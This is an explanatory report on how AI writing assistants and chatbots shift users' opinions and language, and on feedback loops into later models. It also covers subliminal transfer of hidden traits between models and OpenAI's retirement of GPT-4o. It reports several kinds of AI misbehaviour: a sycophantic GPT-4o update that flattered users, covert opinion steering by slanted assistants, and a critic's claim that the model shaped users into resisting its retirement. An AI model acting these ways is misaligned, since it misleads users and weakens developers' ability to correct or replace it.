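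*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on two newer experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In one, suggestions favouring standardised testing moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested text.

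Weeks before the other experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Opinions then moved towards the assistant's side, while those of the control group did not change. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

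These experiments are good evidence that a developer, or a government with power over a developer, could use a writing assistant to influence opinion. They are weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, which have milder leanings and mostly help with emails that take no position. Williams-Ceci also suggests that people may have adjusted their stated opinions to match what they had just written, in which case the shift might not last long.

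### How long the effects last

Neither study of slanted writing assistants followed people for long enough to find out. Longer follow-ups mostly come from studies of chatbots designed to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults spent about nine minutes discussing a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 people rated their attitudes again after five to ten months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested about 50 people on moral judgements. The table lists these studies alongside the word game and the student essays.

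| What people did | Effect at the time | Effect later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played a word game with a chatbot | 61% used its word, 17% the other | 58% and 23% | 3 minutes |
| Wrote an essay with AI allowed | 22 points more text flagged as AI-generated | No difference in an essay written without AI | One week |
| Discussed moral judgements with a chatbot | 0.107 on an index of persuasion | 0.128 | Two weeks |
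| Discussed politics with GPT-4o | Full effect | 36% to 42% of it left | One month |
| Talked with an AI persuader | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |

The moral effect appears to grow, but the sample was small and the two-week result only just reached statistical significance after the researchers removed two outliers. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that people who had talked with a model that argued from moral duties leaned that way afterwards, then drifted part of the way back, which is a more ordinary pattern than a growing effect. Those who had talked with a utilitarian model showed no significant drift.

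About a seventh of the AI's effect on political opinions remained in the longest follow-up. At the first month's rate of fading, almost nothing would remain after ten months, so a small part of the effect may last much longer than the rest. However, these results come from two studies that used different conversations, so they can't be joined into one curve. Human persuaders' effect also faded, from 7.3 points to 0.4. When the AI and professional fundraisers asked people for donations instead, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

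The student essays provide a useful null result about style. A week after using AI, students wrote no more like a chatbot than students who had never been allowed to use it. But ChatGPT itself had written some of the AI-like text in their earlier essays, so it is unsurprising that this text disappeared. An AI detector could also easily miss a few borrowed words.

### Do people think the model writes better?

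Many people prefer a model's version of their opinion to their own. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from each writer's rating, notes or paragraph. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their view, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and usually slightly.

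Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no strict preference in the rest. They had already written their own, so they weren't choosing the AI version to save effort. Just over half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better than they had.

Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI judged the same writers to be more confident, better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers when they used AI. This gave writers a further reason to prefer it. Readers also judged the writers' politics to be more extreme with AI, which most writers said they would not want. In a follow-up, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers about such effects, but those writers still preferred the AI version about as often.

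This is a kind of prestige, but it belongs to AI prose in general. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT changed readers' impressions in the same directions and by almost the same amount. Someone who comes to depend on ChatGPT to sound educated could switch to DeepSeek and still sound educated.

People can also prefer the model's paragraph without believing that their own English is inferior, just as a politician may think a speechwriter has put things better without feeling ashamed of how she talks. Röttger and colleagues studied adults in Britain, whereas Phillipson was mainly concerned with people whose own language or variety has lower status. A large survey of whether Indian or Nigerian users think a chatbot's English is more correct than theirs would be a more direct test, but none seems to exist.

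### Legitimate English and the trouble with "delve"

Scholars of World Englishes, the varieties of English used around the world, have begun to examine this question, mostly through argument and examples. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) argues that AI reinforces the belief that one variety of English is inherently more correct than others. He cites tests by Fleisig and colleagues in which GPT models' replies to less standard varieties contained 25% more demeaning content than their replies to standard American English, and showed 9% more failures of comprehension. A Jamaican who gets worse answers in Jamaican English has a practical reason to type in American English, so American forms could spread even among people who don't see them as more prestigious.

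*Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026) is a written discussion among five sociolinguists. Esther Airemionkhale, a Nigerian doctoral researcher in the United States, comes closest to describing what Phillipson had in mind. She points out that people wrote the text that models learn from, yet "somehow, we judge GenAI as a better writer". But she rewords her own sentences when they contain "delve" or "underscore", in case a reviewer thinks a chatbot wrote them. This is one person's account, and it includes both admiration for AI's style and a wish to avoid it.

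A model can lower a word's standing by making it common, as happened with "delve." Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words in online news until 2022, and 4.7 times in 2023. In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham posted that the word was a sign that ChatGPT had written a text, and the post drew more than 17 million views. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT. Several saw in the post an old suspicion of Africans who write English well.

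A *Guardian* article by Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT got the word "delve" from African workers who rated its answers, because the word is common in Nigerian business English. Ugwuanyi rejects this because "delve" is most frequent in news from Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and Nigeria is not near the top. His evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Hern was comparing Nigerian business English with British and American usage. "Delve" could be much less frequent in Nigerian news than in Malaysian news and still be more frequent than in British or American news.

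The backlash against "delve" did nothing for Nigerian English, wherever the word came from. Americans who avoid it are defending their own idea of natural English against a machine, while Nigerians who grew up with it now have to explain why they use it. People can therefore resist AI's style without changing the hierarchy among varieties of English. This differs from the resistance in the Cameroonian and Pakistani textbooks that put English to local use.

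### What second-language writers gain

Scholars whose first language is Korean or Portuguese may want to sound like everyone else. Iker Erdocia, another sociolinguist in the discussion, says AI tools can be particularly helpful to multilingual researchers and to those without much institutional support, though he doubts that they make publishing democratic. If readers take AI-assisted writers for native speakers, as Röttger and colleagues found, they may no longer discount a good argument because of an awkward preposition.

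The same help weakens signs of a writer's native language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found weaker traces of researchers' native languages in English abstracts written since chatbots became common, and still weaker traces after a model rewrote the text. The rewriting test put every abstract through one model, so it shows the most these traces could weaken if all researchers did the same.

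Learners may also keep some of what they gain from using a model. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had been allowed to use AI wrote better essays without it a week later, by 0.24 standard deviations, and knew more about the subject. Those who had used ChatGPT mainly to write for them had lost their advantage by then. The students were at an American college and the study did not single out second-language writers, but it is evidence that using a model can improve what a person can do alone. In Phillipson's terms, this would be additive learning, with no sign of the subtractive kind.

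### From wording to reasoning

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make the broadest claim in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, that models are narrowing people's language, perspectives and ways of reasoning. They worry that models may come to define what counts as "credible speech, correct perspective, or even good reasoning". This is close to internalised prestige, but it applies to thought as well as language.

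Their case is strongest on language and ideas. They cite research in which it was harder to infer an author's politics, gender or age from text that a model had polished. In other experiments, people who used ChatGPT to brainstorm produced more ideas, in more detail, but different people's ideas were more alike.

On reasoning, however, much of the evidence that Sourati and colleagues cite is about models rather than people. In one example, telling GPT-4o to reason step by step made it four times slower to learn a classification with exceptions. That is a reason to be careful with step-by-step instructions, but it does not show that people who read such answers start reasoning the same way. Sourati and colleagues also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connections between regions when people wrote with a model. These recordings describe people during the task, when they were presumably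 doing less of the work themselves, as people do with a calculator, so they do not show a lasting change in how people reason.

Even essays do not become more uniform in every respect. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays on six features of their structure. AI improved their quality and made some features more alike, but the essays became more varied in how many perspectives they considered and how they moved between abstract and concrete points. With more specific instructions, the same model also increased variety in depth of argument, which it had otherwise reduced. The study did not observe students working with a chatbot over several exchanges, so it is better evidence about essays than about how students think.

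Sourati and colleagues accept that a common standard can help people understand one another and protect speakers of low-status dialects from prejudice. They also acknowledge that nobody has followed users long enough to know whether their memory or reasoning changes, or whether any such change could be reversed.

### Years and generations

The longest follow-up here covers ten months after a single experiment, but many people use a chatbot every day, and repetition could make a large difference. Suppose each conversation moves someone's opinion by *e* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect remains at the next conversation. The total then levels off at *e*/(1 − *r*). If 40% of the effect remains after a month, monthly conversations lead to a total of about 1.7*e*. With daily conversations and the same steady rate of fading, *r* is about 0.97 and the total is about 33*e*.

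An immediate effect of ten points would then add up to 330 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible. The effect must therefore shrink with repeated conversations, or people must start to resist, but no experiment has shown how soon either happens. Most people also hear other opinions between conversations, and few chatbots argue for the same thing every day.

No study has compared adults who learned to write with AI as children with adults who did not, because the first group does not exist yet. A child who was six when ChatGPT came out is now about ten. Irish declined as a home language when parents stopped speaking it to their children. Experiments on adults with settled habits could easily miss a similar change between generations.

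No study has tested whether absorbing a model's habits makes people less willing to switch to another. Researchers could have people use one assistant for several months, then offer them a rival that writes differently and see whether its English seems wrong to them.

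## Does what users absorb return to later models?

Someone who picks up a phrase from ChatGPT may later write it on her company's website. If a developer trains a new model on that page, the new model will use the phrase slightly more often, and more people may pick it up. A habit could outlast the model that started it by going round this loop:

1. People take something from a model's answers, such as a word or an opinion.
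2. They put it into text they publish, or favour it when they rate other answers.
3. A developer collects the text or the ratings and trains a new model on them.
4. The new model produces more of the same, and people meet it again.

A model's text can also reach later models without users absorbing any of it, because people can publish the text as it is and a developer can train a new model directly on an old one's answers.

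### Parents, children and models

Researchers call the human version of this process iterated learning. *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) gives the usual definition, in which each person learns a behaviour by observing someone who learned it the same way. A child hears only a small sample of a language. Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton (2024) explain in *An iterated learning model of language change* that anyone who passes a language on has to generalise beyond the examples they heard. Learners fill the gaps according to their own biases, and the changes accumulate. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation with 300 generations of small neural networks, in which random meanings for words like "all" and "most" could turn into the orderly kinds found in human languages.

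According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if each learner in a chain reasons by the rules of probability and learns only from the one before, the chain ends up at whatever the learners expected before they saw any data. Experiments with people had a similar result. Participants passed on a relationship between two quantities, and within four generations they settled on a rising straight line, whatever the first participant had seen. These results suggest that a long chain preserves the biases that all the learners share and loses the first teacher's habits.

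Models differ from children because developers can put text from before ChatGPT into every training set, so that new models also learn from people whom no chatbot influenced. Developers also have more choice over what a model learns from than any parent has over what a child learns from.

### Counting the same opinion twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the loop could lock a whole population into a false belief. In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as how much money a new tax would raise. At each step, each person makes a noisy measurement and tells the AI what they now believe and how sure they are. The AI combines these beliefs and announces the result, which people then combine with their own measurements.

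A "trust matrix" records how much each member trusts each of the others. With two users it looks like this:

| | Trust in the AI | Trust in user 1 | Trust in user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

A value of 1 means taking someone's stated certainty at face value, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. The entries between users are 0 because users do not talk to one another.

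Users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it already contains their own earlier opinions. Suppose the AI has one unit of certainty. Each of the *N* − 1 users takes on λ₂ units, and the AI then counts λ₁ times that amount from each user. After one round trip, the original unit has become (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If that number is more than 1, certainty grows exponentially, while each new round of measurements adds only a fixed amount, so everyone becomes sure of whatever the early measurements suggested, including their errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if the number is 1 or less.

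With 100 users and one AI, *N* is 101. If trust is 0.1 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, the threshold above which lock-in occurs. In the simulations, a product of 0.9 led to the truth, while 1.1 led to a false belief in all 15 runs.

If an AI trusts each user as much in a crowd of millions as in a group of ten, even a tiny amount of trust seems to be enough for lock-in when a product has 500 million users. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. Suppose a developer gives all users together a fixed total weight *k*, so that λ₁ is *k*/(*N* − 1). The number of users then cancels out, and lock-in requires *k*λ₂ to be above 1. If *k* is 1 and people discount what the AI tells them at all (λ₂ < 1), there is no lock-in. The danger therefore depends on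 whether a model becomes more certain simply because more people repeat the same thing.

The model also leaves out that people whose own measurements kept contradicting a confident AI would probably trust it less, which would lower λ₂ and could bring the product below 1. Qiu and colleagues extend their theorem to trust that varies over time, but whether people would lower their trust soon enough is an empirical question. Qiu and colleagues also name two forces against lock-in: people's attempts to check facts, and abilities that models gain independently of human opinion, for example from mathematics problems with checkable answers. These should help most with a question like the tax, because people could not discover by measurement that they had settled on the wrong view of what adult children owe their parents.

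### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with beliefs written in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with different opinions on a question from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One question was whether history would consider US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure by her own ideals because she did not retire after her second cancer diagnosis. Another copy played an expert who read everyone's opinions and combined them into one statement. The simulated people then revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the expert.

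On all four questions tested, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg case, the average began near 0.5 and ended around 0.9.

An expert that only averaged opinions would have left that group near 0.5. Something else must have moved it, possibly GPT-4.1 nano's own leanings, since every participant was a copy of the same model. Griffiths and Kalish's result suggests that a chain of identical learners would behave this way. The simulation shows that copies of one model can reach an extreme view through their exchanges, but it is weak evidence about people. The participants also had no access to outside evidence after the start, which Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include.

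### What people wrote to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They used a model to extract the concepts in people's messages and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. The messages are varied if two concepts picked at random usually sit on distant branches. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

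Over the year, these concepts became less varied in messages to GPT-4 but more varied in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers included all concepts, variety fell for both models.

They then checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which would suggest that training on recent human data had strengthened the loop. By their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. Some other measures showed no clear change after the last GPT-3.5 update, and one showed weak signs of more variety.

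A further test followed the most active 1% of users, to rule out a change in who was using the site. All six versions showed less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the one using the main measure fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). The six versions reuse many of the same messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

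Even a clear drop would not prove there is a loop. A new version that is better at programming or refuses different requests can change what people ask about, whether or not its developer trained it on newer human text. The range of subjects in people's messages is also only a rough guide to what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments, which would be much more convincing.

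If the loop exists, it mainly entrenches what users already believe. In the mathematical model, the AI has no opinions of its own, and the false belief comes from users' early errors. This is a different worry from a developer choosing values for everyone. It also isn't limited to one company, because rival developers whose models learn from the same public could all repeat the same mistake.

### When writers and models adapt to each other

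A developer's choices do matter in Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, at least at first. They model how often writers use particular forms, such as one spelling or another. Each writer has a preferred frequency *r*, and the AI uses the form with frequency *q*. A writer's conformity, λ, is between 0 and 1 and measures how far they give in to the AI's habits. If the AI stays the same, each writer's usage gradually approaches

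(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*

Suppose Asha prefers "while" to "whilst" 80% of the time and Ben prefers it 20% of the time. Both have a conformity of 0.5, and their AI writes "while" 60% of the time. Asha settles at 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60, or 70%, and Ben at 40%. The gap between them halves from 60 points to 30.

If the developer then replaces the model with one that writes "while" 30% of the time, Asha moves to 55% and Ben to 25%. Both follow the new norm, but they are still 30 points apart. The model sets the norm, while how similar they are depends on how much they conform to it. If they stop conforming, they return to 80% and 20%.

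That return depends on users' preferences staying the same, which the model assumes. If years of writing with the first AI had turned their habits into preferences, they would now prefer "while" 70% and 40% of the time, even without any AI. With the new AI, they would move to 50% and 35%, only 15 points apart. Repeatedly replacing the AI could then gradually erase differences that a single AI had only hidden.

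Thejaswi and colleagues also let the AI learn from the writers. If the developer keeps retraining a shared model on Asha's and Ben's text, the model's frequency moves to the average of their preferences, 50%, wherever it started. Asha and Ben settle at 65% and 35%. In a third version, each writer has a personal AI that learns partly from that writer alone. The table compares the results for Asha and Ben.

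| What the writers use | The AI's frequency | Asha | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, fixed at 60% | 60% | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| One AI, fixed at 30% | 30% | 55% | 25% | 30 |
| One AI, retrained on both | 50% | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Personal AIs, with half of what they learn coming from their own user | 60% and 40% | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Personal AIs that learn only from their own user | 80% and 20% | 80% | 20% | 60 |

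In this example, retraining erases the developer's original choice without bringing Asha and Ben closer together. Unlike the equation for competing languages, the example has no tipping point that protects an early lead. If the 60% came from the developer's taste, a feedback loop would gradually replace that taste with the users'. To keep its own norm, the developer would have to hold the AI model fixed or keep correcting it.

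Writers who conform less have more influence on a shared model. If Asha's conformity were 0.2 and Ben's 0.8, the retrained model would settle at using "while" 68% of the time, much closer to her preference than to his. Asha would then use it about 78% of the time and Ben about 58%. In the experiment on writing suggestions, Indians accepted more of the suggested text than Americans did. If that holds more widely, a model that learns from everyone's writing could still drift towards American habits.

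The mathematics covers style but not opinions, and it leaves out teachers, colleagues and books, which may influence people differently. Nobody has measured λ for real writers.

### The price of monoculture

People may conform more than is good for them as a group. In the simplest version of the game that Thejaswi and colleagues analyse, each writer chooses how far to conform to the model's style. Writers gain *b* from sounding like the model, because readers find familiar prose clear and polished. They lose *c* by departing from their own preferred style, and they place a value *θ* on being distinguishable from other writers.

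Suppose *b* is 3, and *θ* and *c* are both 1. A writer who considers only their own interests chooses a conformity of (*b* − *θ*)/(*b* − *θ* + *c*), or two-thirds. But every writer who conforms also makes the others less distinctive. Accounting for that effect replaces *θ* with 2*θ* in the formula, which lowers the best level for the whole group to one-half. Writers therefore keep a third of their individual difference from the model, although everyone would be better off if they kept half.

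The price of monoculture is the variety at the level best for the group divided by the variety that people actually choose. Variety here depends on the square of the difference that writers retain, so the ratio is (1/2)² ÷ (1/3)², or 2.25. It can be arbitrarily high if people value distinctiveness highly and don't much mind giving up their own style. If nobody values distinctiveness, as is nearly the case for a ministry issuing tax forms but not for a literary magazine, the ratio is 1 and conformity is just useful standardisation.

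### How much of the web AI now writes

AI output can return to later models through published text, and the web contains plenty of it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. They estimate that in August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to test contained AI-written or AI-edited text. That share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points before 2025.

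AI text is much more common on some kinds of page than on others.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Most central websites, such as Wikimedia | 11.6% |
| Least central websites, mostly small businesses and personal sites | 27.5% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |

The feedback loop between AI output and training text is therefore further along in English than in other languages, although bad machine translation has done more damage to some very small Wikipedias. AI has not visibly increased the share of English on the web. English-only pages fell from 39.0% of the total in January 2019 to 35.9% in August 2026.

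*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' figure for pages only in English. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues adjusted for the text it misses, which probably explains part of the difference. The share of pages written with AI is therefore uncertain, but both studies found a steep rise.

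New pages contain more AI text than old ones. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew Research Center says are 10% to 15% of pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, put the share at about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. The share among new pages may not keep rising. An analysis by the marketing firm Graphite, cited by Visokay and colleagues, found that AI's share of new English-language articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026.

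Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages resemble one another in meaning somewhat more than other pages do, with average similarity scores of 0.070 and 0.053 respectively. They found no significant fall in the variety of writing styles as AI text spread, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed leaned towards believing that styles had become less varied. Bestvater and colleagues found that the use of some words common in AI text, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled between early 2023 and early 2024 and then levelled off, while dashes went on becoming more common.

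### What developers filter out and put in

A web page influences a model only if a developer trains on it. Developers remove duplicates, spam and badly written pages, but these filters are designed to catch poor text, and AI text is usually fluent. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reconstructed the filters behind FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models, and tested them on pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps automated crawlers in endless pages of nonsense. The filters removed 97% of the pages. One Nepenthes page that reached FineWeb itself contained a sentence about the Red Sox playing against the Dutch, and the language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. Since some obvious nonsense gets through, competent AI-written text, such as a guide to roofing, should pass easily.

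Developers can also use AI detectors or give more weight to text from before 2022. But some don't want to remove all AI text, because they produce it on purpose. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer of a Korean model used a smaller model to rephrase Korean web pages and enrich the training data. The developer can check such text more easily than a random web page, but it is still shaped by the smaller model's habits.

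OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a loop in which a model's answers helped train later models. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. In training that personality, OpenAI had unintentionally given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The habit spread to answers given without the personality, and some of those answers went into the examples used to train later models. GPT-5.5 was released without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

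Users played almost no part in this loop, since the model's answers went straight back into training. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect mainly the first stage of training and to leave post-training largely alone, because developers generate new data for it. But the goblins spread during post-training, through data generated in this way. They were easy to notice, and once OpenAI found the cause, it could remove the reward and filter out the words. A slight tendency to favour one side in family quarrels would be much harder to search for.

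### Traits that filters cannot see

Some traits can pass from one model to another through data that does not mention them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A copy of the original model, trained only on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Models that had learned harmful behaviour also passed it on.

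Ordinary prose can carry a preference in the same way. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a model that preferred dolphins reword sentences unrelated to animals, and removed any rewording that changed the meaning. Training another copy of the model on the reworded sentences increased its preference for dolphins by 19 points. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18 points. However, the preference passed on strongly for only two of the five animals they tested.

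Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA, but vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them, close to the 9% it showed before training.

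Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the first point in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They too found almost no effect when they trained all the weights on about 26,000 examples. But the preference did pass on when they used far more examples, as long as these were new rather than repeated. Developers often train on very large amounts of generated text, so a null result from a small experiment offers limited reassurance.

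Passing a hidden trait to a different model is much harder. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small student models on numbers from other models, which varied in how closely related they were to the students from the start. They counted a transfer when the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every comparison student.

| How teacher and student are related | Runs with a transfer | Typical increase in those runs |
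|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation: the signal relies partly on features of the model that produced it. A company that trained on a rival's answers would therefore pick up the rival's visible habits much more readily than its hidden ones. Hidden traits should pass on best within one company's line of models, especially if it keeps building on the same weights. Even there, the company may be able to block them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that found and stopped such transfers without making the student model worse at its task, though the traits were again preferences for animals.

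## What changes when a model's weights are replaced, and what stays?

The goblin quirk in OpenAI's models persisted through several sets of weights, but once the company found the cause, it could remove the quirk. This ability to change a model for every user at once is the largest difference between AI models and languages, and any forecast based on the history of English has to allow for it.

### Speakers and files

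English exists in the minds of well over a billion people, with no master copy, and it changes only as many of them change how they speak and write. Children pick it up from their parents, but adults have to study a new language. The US State Department's language school gives diplomats about 30 weeks of full-time classes to learn Spanish and 88 weeks to learn Japanese.

Nobody owns a language, and even governments that agree on a small change can struggle to make it. In 1996, Germany, Austria and Switzerland approved new rules for German spelling that bound only schools and public offices. A leading newspaper, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, went back to the old spelling in 2000, and officials revised the rules in 2006.

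A model's weights are files on a developer's servers. When the developer switches a product to new weights, every user gets the new model. They still type into the same box in the same language, so they have almost nothing to learn, although they may need a few days to find out what the new model does well or badly.

A high switching cost *c* entrenches a product and its owner but leaves the model's weights easy to replace. Suppose a user stays with ChatGPT because *c* exceeds what any rival is worth to her. When OpenAI replaces the model inside ChatGPT, she gets the new one automatically, and keeping the old one would take effort. A high *c* may even make the weights easier to replace, because users who find it hard to leave will put up with more.

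### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and users complained to Sam Altman on Reddit that the new model was worse. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). It then withdrew the model in stages.

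| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launched GPT-4o. |
| August 2025 | OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers. |
| Late September 2025 | Users noticed that ChatGPT was sending some emotional or sensitive messages to another model even when they had chosen GPT-4o. |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again. |
| 3 April 2026 | Business and university customers lost it in their customised versions of ChatGPT. |
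| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI shut down the oldest version available to software developers. |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of the two later text versions. |

When it announced the February removal, OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users in April 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, and more by the following January. If OpenAI's percentage was of all these users, 0.1% was at least half a million people.

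Supporters of GPT-4o disputed what the figure meant. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, follows their campaign. In one petition, they pointed out that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, and that free users could not choose GPT-4o. The objection is fair, because if one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice. But even 2% is a small minority for a model that had recently been the main one.

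The campaign for GPT-4o was persistent but small. By October 2026 the largest petition had 23,930 signatures, and another, asking OpenAI to publish the weights for research, had 472. In February about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. A study of nearly 1,500 posts found that some people had come to rely on the model for work and others regarded it as a unique companion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions before it disappeared.

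None of this kept the weights in use in ChatGPT, though the protest won paying subscribers six more months. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that old conversations and customised versions moved to newer models automatically. ChatGPT's web traffic stayed within its usual range. This is strong evidence that a dominant model's weights need not be entrenched, even when the product that uses them is doing well.

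Some of GPT-4o's manner survived. OpenAI says complaints about losing its warmth influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. The company had an interest in presenting the replacement as just as good, and the campaigners evidently disagreed. Still, if a developer recreates a trait because users like it, the trait can outlast any number of models.

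VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's darker view that the model had become so good at pleasing people that it had shaped them into resisting its retirement. The model need not have aimed for this, since people also campaign to save discontinued drinks and television series. But if half of ChatGPT's users had felt as strongly as the campaigners, OpenAI might have found retiring the model too damaging. An AI companion that inspired such attachment in most of its users could be much harder to replace than GPT-4o was.

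### An update that OpenAI took back

OpenAI can also replace weights without changing the model's name. Between May 2024 and May 2025, it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. It withdrew one of them for flattering users. That update also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached all of them by Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT received before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the earlier version back first.

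OpenAI's checks before release had mostly missed the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and chose to trust the users' reaction. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

The quick recovery is reassuring about mistakes that people notice, but less so about a milder slant that users enjoy. A model with that slant could pass the same tests and give OpenAI no reason to restore the old weights.

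### What can outlast the weights

New weights are released into a world that earlier models have already influenced. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that much of today's model behaviour could carry over by default. The essay relies more on reasoning than on measurements, so the judgements in this table are rough.

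| What remains | Who can change it | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Training text and ratings | Developers, in their own collections | Easy for an obvious habit, harder for a general outlook |
| Written rules for a model's behaviour | The developer | Easy to edit, slower to agree on |
| Instructions and software built around a model | Each business that uses it | Often weeks or months of testing |
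| Laws and public expectations | Governments and the public | Usually years |
| Users' habits and tastes | Users themselves | Unknown after years of use |

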